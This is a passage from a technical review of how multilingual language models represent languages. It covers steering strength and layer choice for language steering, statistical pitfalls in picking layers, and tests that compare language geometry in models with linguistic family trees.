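The hidden state therefore has a length of about √L after L layers, which is 2 after four layers and 5 after 25. A steering vector of length 1 is half as long as the hidden state after four layers and a fifth as long after 25. In real models the hidden state should grow faster, because a late layer has to add a longer vector to have much influence on the total.

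*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) avoids the problem by scaling the vector to the hidden state h:

h′ = h + α |h| v, where v has length 1

With α = 0.1, the added vector is a tenth as long as the hidden state at every layer. Repeating the Llama experiment this way would be a better test of modularity. If early steering still damaged the text more than late steering at the same relative strength, the longer hidden states in later layers could not fully explain the difference.

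Other researchers multiply the difference of means without setting its length to 1. In Kirtane and Huang's study, a strength of 3 means three times the gap between the two language means at that layer. In *CLaS-Bench*, it would mean a vector of length 3, regardless of the size of the gap. Curves of steering strength against depth can therefore differ in shape just because the studies use different units.

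### A rule for choosing in advance

Steering at every layer and strength takes a lot of computation. *Multilingual Steering by Design* proposes a rule that needs only the language vectors:

1. At each layer, subtract the mean of all the other languages from each language's mean.
2. Compute the correlation between every pair of these vectors. With 21 languages, this gives a 21 × 21 matrix.
3. Divide the matrix's largest eigenvalue by the sum of all its eigenvalues. The result, f, is the "multilinguality" score, the share of the variation that lies along the single strongest axis.
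4. Define "separability" as 1 − f.
5. Choose the layers where the two scores are equal, which is where f crosses 0.5.

If every pair of vectors had the same positive correlation ρ, the largest eigenvalue would be 1 + 20ρ and the eigenvalues would sum to 21. Uncorrelated vectors would give f = 0.05, and a correlation of 0.475 would give f = 0.5. The idea is that steering needs a balance between shared and language-specific structure. If shared structure dominates, a direction may not be specific enough to select one language, and if it is too weak, the model may be unable to turn the change into fluent text.

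Multilinguality and separability are really one measurement, because separability is defined as what remains after multilinguality. The threshold of 0.5 is a convention, as the paper acknowledges. More seriously, f can't distinguish an axis that all languages share from one that divides them into two opposing groups, because reversing the vectors of half the languages would change the signs of many correlations but leave every eigenvalue the same.

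If the subtracted means were computed from the same 21 languages that are in the matrix, the first step makes opposing groups unavoidable, because the resulting vectors can't all point the same way. A high f might then reflect, for example, a split between Latin and other scripts instead of structure common to all languages. The rule could still pick good layers, but not for the reason given.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the rule selects layer 15, in a region from layers 13 to 15. For Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 42 layers, it selects layers 14 and 23. The main test used translation. For example, a German prompt might ask for a translation of an English sentence while the steering pushed the output towards Arabic. These results use sparse autoencoders trained on all 21 languages. COMET is an automatic score for translation quality.

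| Model | Layer | Output in the steered language (%) | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 | 54.2 | 39.8 |
| | 13 | 58.2 | 66.3 |
| | 15 | 57.0 | 73.3 |
| | 19 | 24.1 | 68.7 |
| | 25 | 0.1 | 11.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 0.0 | 4.1 |
| | 14 | 54.4 | 73.6 |
| | 23 | 24.3 | 58.2 |
| | 32 | 17.1 | 47.4 |
| | 40 | 0.0 | 9.3 |

Steering works best overall at layer 15 in Llama and layer 14 in Gemma. Layer 23 is second best in Gemma, but steering there produces the intended language less than half as often as at layer 14. Because the test covers only five layers per model, it shows that the rule identifies a good region but can't confirm that it finds the best layer.

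Some early layers produced the right language more often than later ones, but with worse translation quality. When the autoencoders were trained only on English text, steering Llama at layer 6 produced the right language 68.8% of the time, compared with 60.9% at layer 15, but translation quality was much lower, at 36.6 instead of 71.6. With Gemma Scope, an openly available set of autoencoders, layer 6 produced the right language 74.4% of the time and layer 14 only 45.0%, though quality was again better at layer 14. The rule therefore seems more useful for balancing language accuracy against translation quality than for maximizing language accuracy alone. Each model also used a single steering strength for all layers, and tuning it at each layer could change which layer works best.

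At Gemma's layer 23, the language vectors group by family, with high correlations within Romance and within Germanic and lower correlations between families. *Multilingual Steering by Design* suggests that this mix of shared and family-specific structure helps explain why the chosen layers steer well. This explanation would be more convincing if the groups were weaker at layers where steering fails. Layer 23 was also clearly worse for steering than layer 14, so a layer with visible family groups isn't necessarily the best choice.

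### Why studies favour different layers

The layers recommended in other studies range from early to late. Kirtane and Huang tried layers 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, and most often selected layer 5 for maths and layer 10 for a test of whether one sentence follows from another. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* also favours early layers. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (Lim, Aji and Cohn, 2025) found that the middle layers worked best. *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching* (2025) steers only the last two layers. In *CLaS-Bench*, the best layer for the difference of means was 20 in Llama but 4 in Aya, even though languages separate late in both models.

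Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies defined success. Kirtane and Huang gave the model worked examples in English followed by a question in another language, and usually wanted steering to help it apply the examples, so the change has to come early enough to affect how the model uses them. Lim and colleagues steered towards English and measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Neither study was trying to change the language of a long answer, and later layers can work well for that. In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025), a language classifier generally gave higher confidence scores to outputs steered at later layers.

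The best layer to steer can depend on the task, even within one model. In *Multilingual Steering by Design*, steering Llama towards the language already used in the prompt improved quality more at deeper layers, while steering it towards a different language worked best near the middle layers.

Steering at an early layer can work even when languages are most separated in late layers. A change at layer 5 stays in the residual stream unless a later layer removes it, and later layers may amplify it along with the model's own language signal. This account fits the stable axes in XLM-R and the small gap in Llama between early steering, which scores above 80, and steering at the best layer, which scores 84.5. It is also a better explanation than the claim in *Want Better Synthetic Data?* that early directions are clearer and become more mixed later, because the measurements in *CLaS-Bench* show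 that language means become easier to separate with depth, at least in Llama.

Conversely, information can be easy to read at a layer that is too late for steering to work. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied emotion in three models that process text, sound and images. The best layer for probing and the best layer for steering were 7, 10 and 9 layers apart in the three models. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, probes did best at the last layer, but adding a "joy" direction there had no more effect than adding a random one.

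Wang and colleagues report that steering at four middle layers was 26 times as strong as steering at the last layer alone. Steering at a single middle layer was about seven times as strong, and its 95% interval just included zero. Their explanation is that a direction works best after the model has formed the relevant information but before it has selected a word. In Qwen, the emotion word typically entered the model's top 50 candidates at layer 23, four layers after the steering peak.

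They turned this into a formula that multiplies readability by the number of layers left, with two thresholds fitted to each model. It predicted the best layer exactly for Qwen and was off by one layer for a second model, but by nine for the third. This fitting makes the successes less impressive. The result also may not carry over to language, which is more directly connected to the choice of output words.

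Languages can look mixed together in plots of hidden states even at layers where probes identify them almost perfectly. Lim and colleagues plotted hidden states for 50 translated questions in Gemma 2 9B. Languages formed groups in the early layers, mostly overlapped from layer 18 to layer 38, and split into Latin and non-Latin scripts at the last layer. The plots show only the directions with the most variation. If hidden states vary by 10 along one direction because of content and by 1 along another because of language, the plot will mostly show differences in content, but a probe can still use the second direction to identify the language.

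*LinguaMap* (2026) found that the similarity between English and five other languages rises in the early layers, stays steady and then falls in the last layers, whereas in *CLaS-Bench* it falls throughout. *LinguaMap* compared hidden states for translations of the same prompts, so the early rise may come from the model representing their shared meaning, which the similarity between language directions would not capture.

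The choice of layer also depends on model size. In Gemma 2 27B, languages overlapped only partly, between layers 14 and 26, and then formed tighter groups again. A layer that works well in one model is therefore only a starting point for a search in another, even within the same series.

### Reporting a curve over layers

Researchers should report results at every layer, or at evenly spaced layers if computation is limited. They should plot readability, separation and steerability as separate curves. For steerability, they should test several strengths at each layer and state the units. For language families, it helps to plot the average similarity within families and between them. Plotting depth as a fraction of the network makes it easier to compare models with different numbers of layers.

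A curve also shows whether the search was wide enough. In their sentence test, Kirtane and Huang selected the largest strength they tried, 3.0, for all 14 languages. For maths, they most often selected layer 5, the earliest layer they tried. The best settings could lie outside the ranges they tried.

Probe accuracy does little to narrow the choice of layer. Sadeghi and Becker found that probing results changed little from three-eighths of the way through the network onwards. A measure of separation may work better. In *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), steering at the three layers with the highest separation scores recovered a median of 100% of the best layer's gain, with 15 test runs instead of 110, but the study steered traits such as sycophancy, not language. A poor choice can do harm. *TopoSteer* (2026) reports that steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama model helped at layer 15, did little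 at early layers and made performance worse at others.

Picking the best-looking layer after seeing the results exaggerates the effect. Suppose that steering gives a true accuracy of 65% at all 32 layers, and that researchers test each layer on 100 questions. The standard error is

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 100) = 4.8 percentage points

If the 32 results were independent, the highest would be about two standard errors too high, so the "best" layer would appear to reach 75%. Real layers are tested on the same questions and contain much of the same information, so the overestimate would usually be smaller, but it would not disappear.

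The remedy is to choose the layer on one set of examples and report its result on another, as Kirtane and Huang did. *CLaS-Bench* describes no separate set for choosing layers and strengths. If the same prompts were used for both choosing and reporting, that is unlikely to explain large gaps between methods, because there are 2,240 prompts for each target language. It could affect a small gap, such as the 1.1 points between the top two steering methods on Aya.

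Searching for the layer with the clearest family groups creates the same problem. If each of 32 independent layers had a 5% chance of showing a "significant" family pattern by luck, the chance that at least one would show it is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. Researchers who shuffle the family labels to get a null comparison should therefore repeat the whole search for each shuffle and record the best layer's score. They should then compare the best score under the real labels with those scores, not with shuffled scores from one layer chosen in advance.

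## Comparing languages and testing the pattern against a family tree

Nineteen languages form 171 pairs, and a list of 171 angles is hard to read. Researchers therefore turn the angles into a tree, with similar languages on neighbouring branches, and compare it with the family tree drawn by linguists. Comparing the two by eye is a weak test, because a clustering program will produce a tree from any table of numbers and readers tend to notice the branches that fit. Better tests measure the agreement and estimate how much of it would occur by chance.

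### From a table of distances to a tree

In the three-number example, the directions were (0, 3, 1) for Spanish and (0, 3, 2) for Portuguese. Suppose that French has the direction (1, 3, 0) and Russian (3, 1, 0). The cosine distances are:

| | Portuguese | French | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Portuguese | | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| French | | | 0.40 |

Hierarchical clustering builds a tree from the bottom up. The version called UPGMA works with averages:

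1. Join the two closest languages. Spanish and Portuguese join at a height of 0.04.
2. Treat them as a group, and average over its members to get its distance from each other language. The group is (0.10 + 0.21)/2 = 0.16 from French and 0.72 from Russian.
3. Join the closest two again. French joins the group at 0.16.
4. Russian joins last, at (0.70 + 0.74 + 0.40)/3 = 0.61.

The tree is easier to read than the table but loses information. In the table, French is much closer to Russian than Portuguese is, yet in the tree all three Romance languages join Russian at 0.61. The heights also depend on the averaging rule. If the program instead used the distance between the closest members of two groups, French would join at 0.10 and Russian at 0.40.

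### Nineteen languages in Llama

Kirtane and Huang clustered their 19 directions at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the parallel sentences of FLORES-200. These are the joins they report:

| Join | Cosine distance | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi and Urdu | 0.024 | Indo-Aryan |
| Catalan and Galician | 0.027 | Romance |
| Bulgarian and Greek | 0.041 | Different branches of Indo-European |
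| Bengali with the Indo-Aryan group | 0.050 | Indo-Aryan |
| Spanish with the Romance group | 0.056 | Romance |
| French with the Romance group | 0.086 | Romance |
| Basque and Turkish | 0.136 | Unrelated |
| Japanese and Chinese | 0.146 | Unrelated |

Another group contains Arabic, Thai, Swahili and Vietnamese, which belong to four different families. Swahili has many Arabic loanwords, and Thai and Vietnamese are both tonal languages of Southeast Asia, but nothing obvious links either pair to the other. These four may be leftovers, since the program has to put every language in a group and none of them has a close relative in the sample.

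Directions from task data gave the same three closest pairs, which Kirtane and Huang take as a sign that the structure is stable. This support is weaker than it seems, because the languages in each pair also shared a data source. The Catalan and Galician directions both came from maths problems, while those for Hindi, Urdu, Bulgarian and Greek all came from a different test. The FLORES-200 tree doesn't have this problem.

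### What chance would produce

The random vectors that Kirtane and Huang clustered for comparison lacked the shared English reference point of the real directions. A matched comparison would go as follows:

1. Draw a random vector for English and for each of the 19 other languages.
2. Give each vector the length of that language's real deviation from the average of all 20.
3. Subtract the English vector from the other 19.
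4. Cluster the results with the same program, and repeat the whole procedure many times.

As with Basque and Turkish, English's distance from the centre could by itself account for the Japanese–Chinese join.

The random vectors should also vary along as few directions as the real ones do. The cosine between two random vectors in d dimensions is typically around 1/√d, which is 0.016 for Llama's 4,096-dimensional hidden states. But *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (Mathewson, 2026) found that differences between languages in a translation model were concentrated in about 13 effective dimensions. With so few dimensions, the typical cosine would be around 0.27, and one or two of 171 unrelated pairs would probably exceed 0.6 by chance. These figures are somewhat high because language families themselves account for some of the concentration, but random vectors in the full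 space still make chance similarity look much rarer than it is.

A simpler approach is to keep the real tree and shuffle the language names on its branches. Only 10 of the 171 pairs belong to the same subfamily: six Romance, three Indo-Aryan and one Slavic. If the names were random, the chance that the Hindi–Urdu and Catalan–Galician positions would each hold two languages from the same subfamily is about 1 in 390. That is strong evidence against luck, though the two pairs were chosen after looking at the tree. A better test would fix a measure in advance, such as the average distance within subfamilies minus the average between them, and compute it for the real names and for each shuffle.

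### Scoring a tree against a reference

A formal test needs a reference tree from outside the model. Glottolog, a catalogue of the world's languages, provides one based on expert classification, and others come from statistical models of vocabulary. Wientzek (2026) notes in *Self-Supervised Lexical Representation Learning for Fast, Large-Scale Phylogenetic Inference* that similar vocabulary can also result from borrowing or chance, so a tree built from average word distances may not reflect descent.

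The choice matters for a language like Norwegian, which descends from Old West Norse, as Icelandic does, but is now far more similar to Danish, a descendant of Old East Norse. A model that groups Norwegian with Danish would match how similar the languages are today but not their ancestry.

Rakshit, Goldberg and Conklin (2026), in *Similarity All The Way Up*, wanted a reference for similarity rather than strict history. They used the Indo-European tree of Heggarty and colleagues (2023), which comes from judgments about which words for 170 concepts share an origin. Its heights are estimated dates of common ancestors. They scored each model's tree in three ways:

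- The cophenetic correlation compares heights. For every pair of languages, it takes the height at which they first meet in each tree, then correlates the two lists.
- The path kernel compares the route from the root of the tree to each language. It measures how far the two routes agree before they first differ.
- The subtree kernel counts branches that match exactly, with the same languages joined in the same order.

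In the four-language example, suppose the reference tree joins Spanish and Portuguese 1,000 years ago, French 1,500 years ago and Russian 6,000 years ago. The tree built above has the same shape. Now suppose a model's tree wrongly swaps French and Portuguese, so that Spanish joins French first.

| Measure | Correct tree | Spanish joined to French first |
|---|---|---|
| Cophenetic correlation | 0.996 | 0.979 |
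| Path kernel | 1 | 0.75 |
| Subtree kernel | 1 | 0.57 |

The cophenetic correlation barely changes, because Russian is still far from the other three. The subtree kernel falls the most, because one wrong pair also prevents every larger branch that contains it from matching. A tree can therefore have a high cophenetic correlation despite many mistakes inside subfamilies.

### Thirty-eight Indo-European languages

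Rakshit and colleagues tested 12 models on 38 Indo-European languages, with 7,500 sentences of web text per language. They did not compute language directions. Instead, they described each language by how its hidden states are spread around the space:

1. Choose a large set of random directions, three times as many as there are numbers in a hidden state.
2. For each token, divide a total weight of 1 among these directions, giving more to those that point the same way as the hidden state.
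3. Average the weights over all the language's tokens. The result is a probability distribution.
4. Compare the distributions of two languages, average the result over all layers, and cluster with UPGMA.

The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two distributions and M is their average, it is

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P log(P/M)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is zero for identical distributions and, with logarithms to base 2, reaches 1 if they don't overlap. With only two directions, weights of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) would give 0.28.

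The tree for XLM-R separated Germanic, Romance and Indo-Aryan. It also grouped the Slavic languages together, except that the two Baltic languages appeared among them, between Slovenian and Serbian. This is a small error, because linguists consider Baltic the closest relative of Slavic.

Script had some influence. Slavic languages written in Cyrillic formed one cluster and those written in Latin letters formed another. But Hindi clustered with Urdu, and Persian was placed next to the languages of northern India, even though Urdu and Persian use the Arabic script. When the researchers added Hebrew and Arabic in an exploratory analysis, the two clustered together despite their different scripts, and neither Persian nor Urdu moved towards them. The Slavic split is harder to interpret because East Slavic languages all use Cyrillic and West Slavic languages all use Latin letters. Only the South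 Slavic languages, which use both, make it possible to separate the effect of script from that of ancestry.

The clearest error was pairing Welsh with Greek, which happened in XLM-R, multilingual BERT and a small Pythia model, although the two languages share little vocabulary. Rakshit and colleagues don't explain it. The clustering method, UPGMA, may contribute. It compares two single languages directly, but compares a language with a group by averaging over all the group's members, some of which will be far away. Languages without close relatives in the sample may therefore pair up with one another. This doesn't explain why Welsh joined Greek rather than, for example, Albanian in three different models.

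BERT and RoBERTa are earlier models trained mainly on English. Their multilingual counterparts, multilingual BERT and XLM-R, have the same architectures but matched the reference tree better on all three measures. This suggests that the resemblance to the tree depends on the training data.

### An early start in training

Pythia is a series of models whose developers saved copies throughout training. In the versions with 160 million and 410 million parameters, Rakshit and colleagues found that the geometry began to align with the reference tree by step 100 of 143,000. They relate this to earlier findings that neural networks learn broad distinctions before finer ones.

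The alignment could also come from shared tokens. Even a model with random parameters gives each token its own starting vector, so if Spanish and Portuguese text contain many of the same tokens, their average hidden states will be similar before the model has learned anything. The right baseline for step 100 is therefore the same model's score at step 0, and the difference between the two scores is the alignment that learning added.

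### Tree scores and accuracy in eight models

Rakshit and colleagues also asked whether models with better trees are better at transferring skills between languages. For eight models, they correlated the tree scores with accuracy on XNLI, a multilingual test of whether one sentence follows from another. The rank correlation with accuracy was 0.81 for the cophenetic correlation (p = 0.02), 0.79 for the path kernel (p = 0.02) and 0.38 for the subtree kernel (p = 0.35). They conclude that getting the broad subfamilies right matters more for performance than getting the nearest neighbours right.

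Eight models are too few to support that comparison. The approximate 95% interval is 0.2 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.81, and −0.5 to 0.9 for the correlation of 0.38. These intervals overlap so much that the true correlations could easily be equal. Several models also come from the same families, so there may be fewer than eight independent observations.

Training on more text in more languages could improve both geometry and transfer, so the first two correlations, even if real, need not mean that good geometry causes good transfer. XNLI covers 15 languages, six of which (Arabic, Chinese, Swahili, Thai, Turkish and Vietnamese) are not Indo-European and so are not in the tree. If the tree scores correlated with accuracy across all 15, that would fit better with general multilingual quality than with a specific benefit from Indo-European structure.

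The researchers chose older models partly because these come in English and multilingual versions, while nearly all recent models are multilingual. This choice suits the comparison of training data, but it leaves open whether the correlation with accuracy holds among current models.

### Why pairs of languages are not independent data points

Studies with many languages often correlate two tables of distances directly. With 88 languages there are 3,828 pairs, but these aren't independent, because each language appears in 87 of them. If a model represents Tamil poorly, all 87 distances involving Tamil go up together. An ordinary significance test treats them as 87 separate pieces of evidence, so its p-value is far too small.

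A Mantel test avoids this by shuffling whole languages:

1. Correlate the distances in the two tables.
2. Shuffle the language names in one table, moving each language's row and column together.
3. Correlate the tables again, and repeat this many times.
4. Count how often a shuffled table does at least as well as the real one.

Shuffling moves all of Tamil's distances together, so a badly represented language distorts the shuffled results as much as the real result. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,000, which occurs when no shuffle gives a correlation as strong as the real one.

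### Word lists in multilingual BERT

Rama, Beinborn and Eger (2020), in *Probing Multilingual BERT for Genetic and Typological Signals*, used this kind of test on a model trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. They fed it single words without context, taken from two word lists. PanLex had 207 basic concepts and covered 99 of the model's languages, while NorthEuraLex had 1,016 concepts and covered 54. They defined the distance between two languages as the average cosine distance between their words for the same concept.

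They compared the resulting trees with Glottolog's by checking groups of four languages. If Glottolog's tree pairs Spanish with Italian and Russian with Ukrainian, the model's tree should do the same. The score is the share of such groups that the model's tree pairs differently. Four languages can form two pairs in three ways, so a random tree would score about 0.67.

With PanLex and UPGMA, the error fell from 0.34 for the input vectors to 0.17 at layer 2, the best result. But a second algorithm, neighbour joining, had an error of 0.30 from the same distances, and its best result was 0.25, at layer 6. A study that reports one tree from one algorithm can therefore overstate how precisely it has measured a model's match to the reference.

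Rama and colleagues then predicted the distances from five factors at once: family relationship, geography, grammar, sound patterns and inventories of speech sounds. Family relationship was the strongest predictor. Geography was never significant for PanLex. Across layers, the five factors together explained 23–41% of the variation for PanLex and 30–55% for NorthEuraLex, leaving much of it unexplained.

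Script was not one of the five factors, so some of the effect attributed to family could have come from script. The family signal was strongest in the early layers and rose again in the last one, which gives some reason to suspect this, because Chang and colleagues saw clustering by script at the same points in XLM-R. In a plot of layer 2, Russian and Ukrainian also appeared near Cyrillic word lists for Azeri and Kazakh, which are Turkic languages. However, Azeri lists in different scripts appeared together.

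The model was poor at matching translations. Rama and colleagues took a word in one language, ranked all the words of another by their similarity to it, and checked how high the correct translation came. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model averaged 0.16, against 0.03 for guessing. A model can therefore produce a fairly good family tree without representing meaning in the same way across languages, perhaps from similar spellings alone.

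### The NLLB-200 study

NLLB-200 is Meta's translation model for 200 languages. Mathewson studied the part of the 600-million-parameter version that processes the source text, using words for 101 basic concepts in 135 languages. Each word appeared alone or inside an English carrier sentence, "I saw a … near the river."

For 88 of the languages, Mathewson compared distances in the model with phonetic distances from ASJP, a database of transcribed word lists. The phonetic distance is the number of changes needed to turn one word into another, divided by the length of the longer word. Turning Spanish "noche" into Italian "notte" takes two changes, and both words have five letters, so the distance is 0.4.

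The Mantel correlation was only 0.13 with the carrier sentence (p = 0.020) and 0.24 with bare words (p = 0.001). The English carrier sentence makes languages look more alike because each word's hidden state includes information from the same surrounding English words.

Most of the weakness comes from the reference. Unrelated languages have almost no words in common, so their phonetic distances are all close to 1, and there is little variation for the model's distances to match. Such pairs make up 82% of the total. The correlation looks very different when the pairs are separated by how closely they are related:

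| Pairs, with the carrier sentence | Number | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same subfamily | 321 | 0.65 |
| Different branches of Indo-European | 374 | 0.10 |
| Different families | 3,133 | 0.04 |

The correlation of 0.65 means that, even among close relatives, the model's distances between languages tend to increase with how far their words have drifted apart. The ordinary test gives a p-value of 2.4 × 10⁻⁴⁰. Mathewson also ran 9,999 shuffles that moved languages only within their own subfamily, so that differences between subfamilies could not produce a low p-value. This gave 0.0001, which is the smallest value possible with that many shuffles and a much more realistic measure of the evidence.

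To test whether script explains the pattern, Mathewson kept only the 53 pairs of languages within a subfamily that use different scripts, such as Hindi and Urdu or Russian and Polish. The correlation was 0.57 with the carrier sentence and 0.60 with bare words. This is good evidence that script alone doesn't produce the pattern in NLLB-200. However, the p-values are calculated as if the 53 pairs were independent, but a language that differs in script from most of its relatives can appear in many of them.

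### Distances from attention and from weights

In *Pretrained Multilingual Transformers Reveal Quantitative Distance Between Human Languages*, Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared languages using attention instead of averaged hidden states. They had M2M-100, another translation model, translate the same English sentences into 81 languages and recorded how much attention each English word received. They then measured how much these attention patterns differed between each pair of languages.

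Urdu was closer to Hindi (1.27) than to Persian (1.49), whose script it shares. Contact between languages also affected the distances, as Finnish and Estonian were closer to the neighbouring Baltic languages than to Hungarian, which they are related to. Welsh was about equally far from French, Tagalog and Swahili (1.54–1.55), which suggests that its odd place in other trees may reflect a lack of close neighbours more than any real resemblance.

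The same study shows how a tree can misrepresent its own distances. Zhao and colleagues used neighbour joining, which at each step joins the two languages with the lowest value of

(n − 2) × distance(i, j) − (sum of i's distances) − (sum of j's distances)

where n is the number of languages. The two sums favour languages that are far from everything else. Yiddish, a Germanic language, was closest to West Frisian (1.55) and Luxembourgish (1.61), and at least 1.63 from every Austronesian language. The tree nevertheless put it next to the Austronesian branch, because both were far from most other languages. Overall, distances in the tree had a correlation of 0.99 with the original ones, so even an excellent summary can have a family relationship wrong.

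Shamrai and Hamolia (2025), in *Deep Language Geometry*, compared 106 languages by which of a model's weights matter most for each one. They scored every weight using

importance = weight² / (matching diagonal entry of (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹)

where X holds the vectors that enter a layer when the model reads text in that language, and λ is a small constant. They marked each weight as above or below the median, and defined the distance between two languages as the number of weights with different marks. They then averaged the results over three models and three collections of text.

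When they sorted the languages into as many clusters as there are families, the agreement with the real families was 0.116, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With subfamilies it was 0.434. The first figure is low partly because more than half the languages are Indo-European, and the algorithm divided them among several clusters. Many languages were nearly as close to another cluster as to their own, and the average separation score was about 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. Some links between families seemed to reflect contact between languages. Tajik, a relative of Persian, was connected to Turkic languages, and Vietnamese was close to Chinese.

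This method is not fully independent of the hidden states. The weights are the same for every language, so all the differences come from X, which the model computes from its hidden states. The method summarizes those states differently, using how their entries vary together as well as their averages. Subfamilies show up in both summaries, which is reassuring.

The distances did not help with training. Shamrai and Hamolia trained a small Llama model first on Turkish, which was close to Crimean Tatar in their results, and then on Crimean Tatar. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell only from 5.48 to 5.36, which was not significant.

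### Distance and direction are different measures

Most of these tests don't measure whether two languages share a direction. Suppose that four languages have the following deviations from the common centre:

| Language | Deviation |
|---|---|
| A | (0, 3) |
| B | (0, 1) |
| C | (0.3, 0) |
| D | (0, 0.3) |

A and B point in exactly the same direction but are 2 units apart, while C and D are at right angles and only 0.42 apart. Cosine similarity would pair A with B, but a distance measure would put C and D closer together. A distance measure can therefore make languages near the centre look related just because none of them is very distinctive.

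The method of Rakshit and colleagues compares whole distributions, so in principle it also picks up differences in spread. In practice it should mostly reflect the means. The cosine between a hidden state of 768 numbers and a random direction is typically about 0.036. The method divides this by 0.1 and takes the exponential to get the weight. For numbers this small, exp(z) is roughly 1 + z, so averaging the weights over tokens is nearly the same as averaging the hidden states first. Under this approximation,

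JS ≈ |u − v|² / (8 × 768 × 0.1²)

with natural logarithms, where u and v are the two language means after scaling every hidden state to length 1. This has one advantage over comparing directions: the distance between two means is the same whichever reference point researchers subtract. But it mixes the angle between two directions with their lengths.

Word lists add something else. Mathewson splits each word's hidden state into an overall average, a part for the concept, a part for the language and a remainder. For squared distances, averaging over concepts gives

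average distance² = |difference between language parts|² + average |difference between remainders|²

The first term compares the languages' directions and lengths. The second reflects how each language represents particular words, and could be small for related words such as "noche" and "notte". In NLLB-200, with bare words, the language part accounts for 25.7% of the variation and the remainder for 29.6%, so the language part makes up just under half of the average squared distance. With the carrier sentence, the figures are 3.8% and 31.8%, and its share is about a tenth. These shares are approximate because Mathewson used cosine distances. Although the language part's share is smaller with the carrier sentence, the correlation within subfamilies was higher (0.65, compared with 0.57 for bare words), which suggests that the correlation comes largely from individual words.

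The strongest statistical evidence for family structure therefore does not concern language directions. Kirtane and Huang clustered language directions but did not formally test the clusters against a reference tree. Researchers could combine the two approaches by computing a direction for each of the 38 Indo-European languages from parallel text, subtracting the average of all the languages, and comparing the cosine distances at each layer with the reference tree. A Mantel test that shuffled languages only among those with the same script would then show whether the angles follow the tree beyond what shared script explains.

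## Separating what a family shares from what each language adds

A tree can show that the Spanish and Portuguese directions are similar, but it can't show whether both contain the same separable part. In the simplest model of a shared component, each direction is the sum of a family part and a language part:

d(l) = a f + b s(l)

Here f is the family direction and s(l) belongs to language l alone. Both have length 1, so a and b are the lengths of the two parts. Suppose that f and all the language parts are at right angles to one another. Only the family part then contributes to the dot product of two directions, which is a², and each direction has squared length a² + b². The cosine similarity within the family is

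cos = a² / (a² + b²)

With a = 3 and b = 1, it is 9/10. The same fraction of each direction's squared length comes from the family part.

The model also predicts that all pairs within a family are equally similar. This does not hold for Romance languages in Llama, where Spanish and Portuguese are closer to each other than to French. A family might have subgroups with their own shared parts, or it might be a chain in which each language resembles its neighbours but no part is common to all of them. Three vectors in a plane at 0, 45 and 90 degrees form such a chain, since neighbours have a cosine of 0.71 and the outer two have a cosine of 0.

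### Leaving one language out

If researchers estimate the family direction by averaging the family's language directions, the result will overlap with every language in the average, even if the languages are unrelated. For example, if four unrelated directions have equal length and are all at right angles, each has a cosine of 0.5 with their average. Leaving the language being tested out of the average lowers its cosine to 0, the correct value for an unrelated language.

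In the three-number example, the directions for Spanish (0, 3, 1) and French (1, 3, 0) average to (0.5, 3, 0.5), which is an estimate of what the family shares. Its cosine is 0.90 with Portuguese (0, 3, 2), 0.46 with Russian (3, 1, 0) and 0.21 with Japanese (3, 0, 1). The Portuguese direction is the sum of a part along this estimate, about (0.5, 3.2, 0.5), and a remainder, about (−0.5, −0.2, 1.5), which is the estimate of what Portuguese adds.

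These directions are measured from English, so their average also keeps the English part they share. Even with four unrelated languages, the cosine between one direction and the average of the other three would be 0.61. Subtracting the average of many languages instead of English mostly avoids this. Researchers can also repeat the calculation with groups that mix languages from different families and check that real families score higher.

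An average of n languages also retains some of their individual parts, with a combined length of b/√n. Dot products between different languages avoid this problem. Their average estimates a², the squared length of the family part, while the languages' average squared length estimates a² + b², which includes the individual part. For Spanish, Portuguese and French, the dot products are 11, 9 and 9 and the squared lengths are 10, 13 and 10, so the family part accounts for about 9.7/11, or 88%, of the squared length.

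Marinov, Sharma and colleagues tried to separate the effects of family and language in real models, but they used different vectors and a different measure of angle. They took both from earlier work on how models represent concepts.

### The causal inner product

At the end of the network, the model compares its last hidden state λ with a vector γ(y) for each word y that it could output next. The probability of each word is

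P(y) ∝ exp(λ · γ(y))

The angles between these output-word vectors can change without changing the model's predictions. Suppose two of the vectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. Doubling the first number in every output-word vector turns them into (2, 1) and (2, −1), with a cosine of 0.6. If the first number in every hidden state is also halved, all the dot products stay the same, and so do the predictions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that the training objective depends only on these predictions, so it doesn't determine which angles are "right".

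They propose choosing a measure of angle that puts concepts at right angles if they can vary independently. They call it a causal inner product, and estimate it like this:

1. Collect counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of words that differ in only one concept. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, and "king" and "roi" differ in language.
2. Subtract the vectors in each pair and average the differences. This gives a direction for a contrast such as English→French.
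3. Identify concepts that can vary freely, which they call causally separable. The words "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination of language and gender, so English→French and male→female are separable. English→French and English→Russian are not, because a word can't be changed from English into both.
4. Assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. Learning that a randomly chosen word is French, for example, says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman.
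5. Compute the covariance matrix Σ of all the output-word vectors, and replace the ordinary dot product with ⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v.

Step 5 is equivalent to "whitening" the vectors and then using ordinary dot products:

g(y) = Σ^(−1/2) (γ(y) − average γ)

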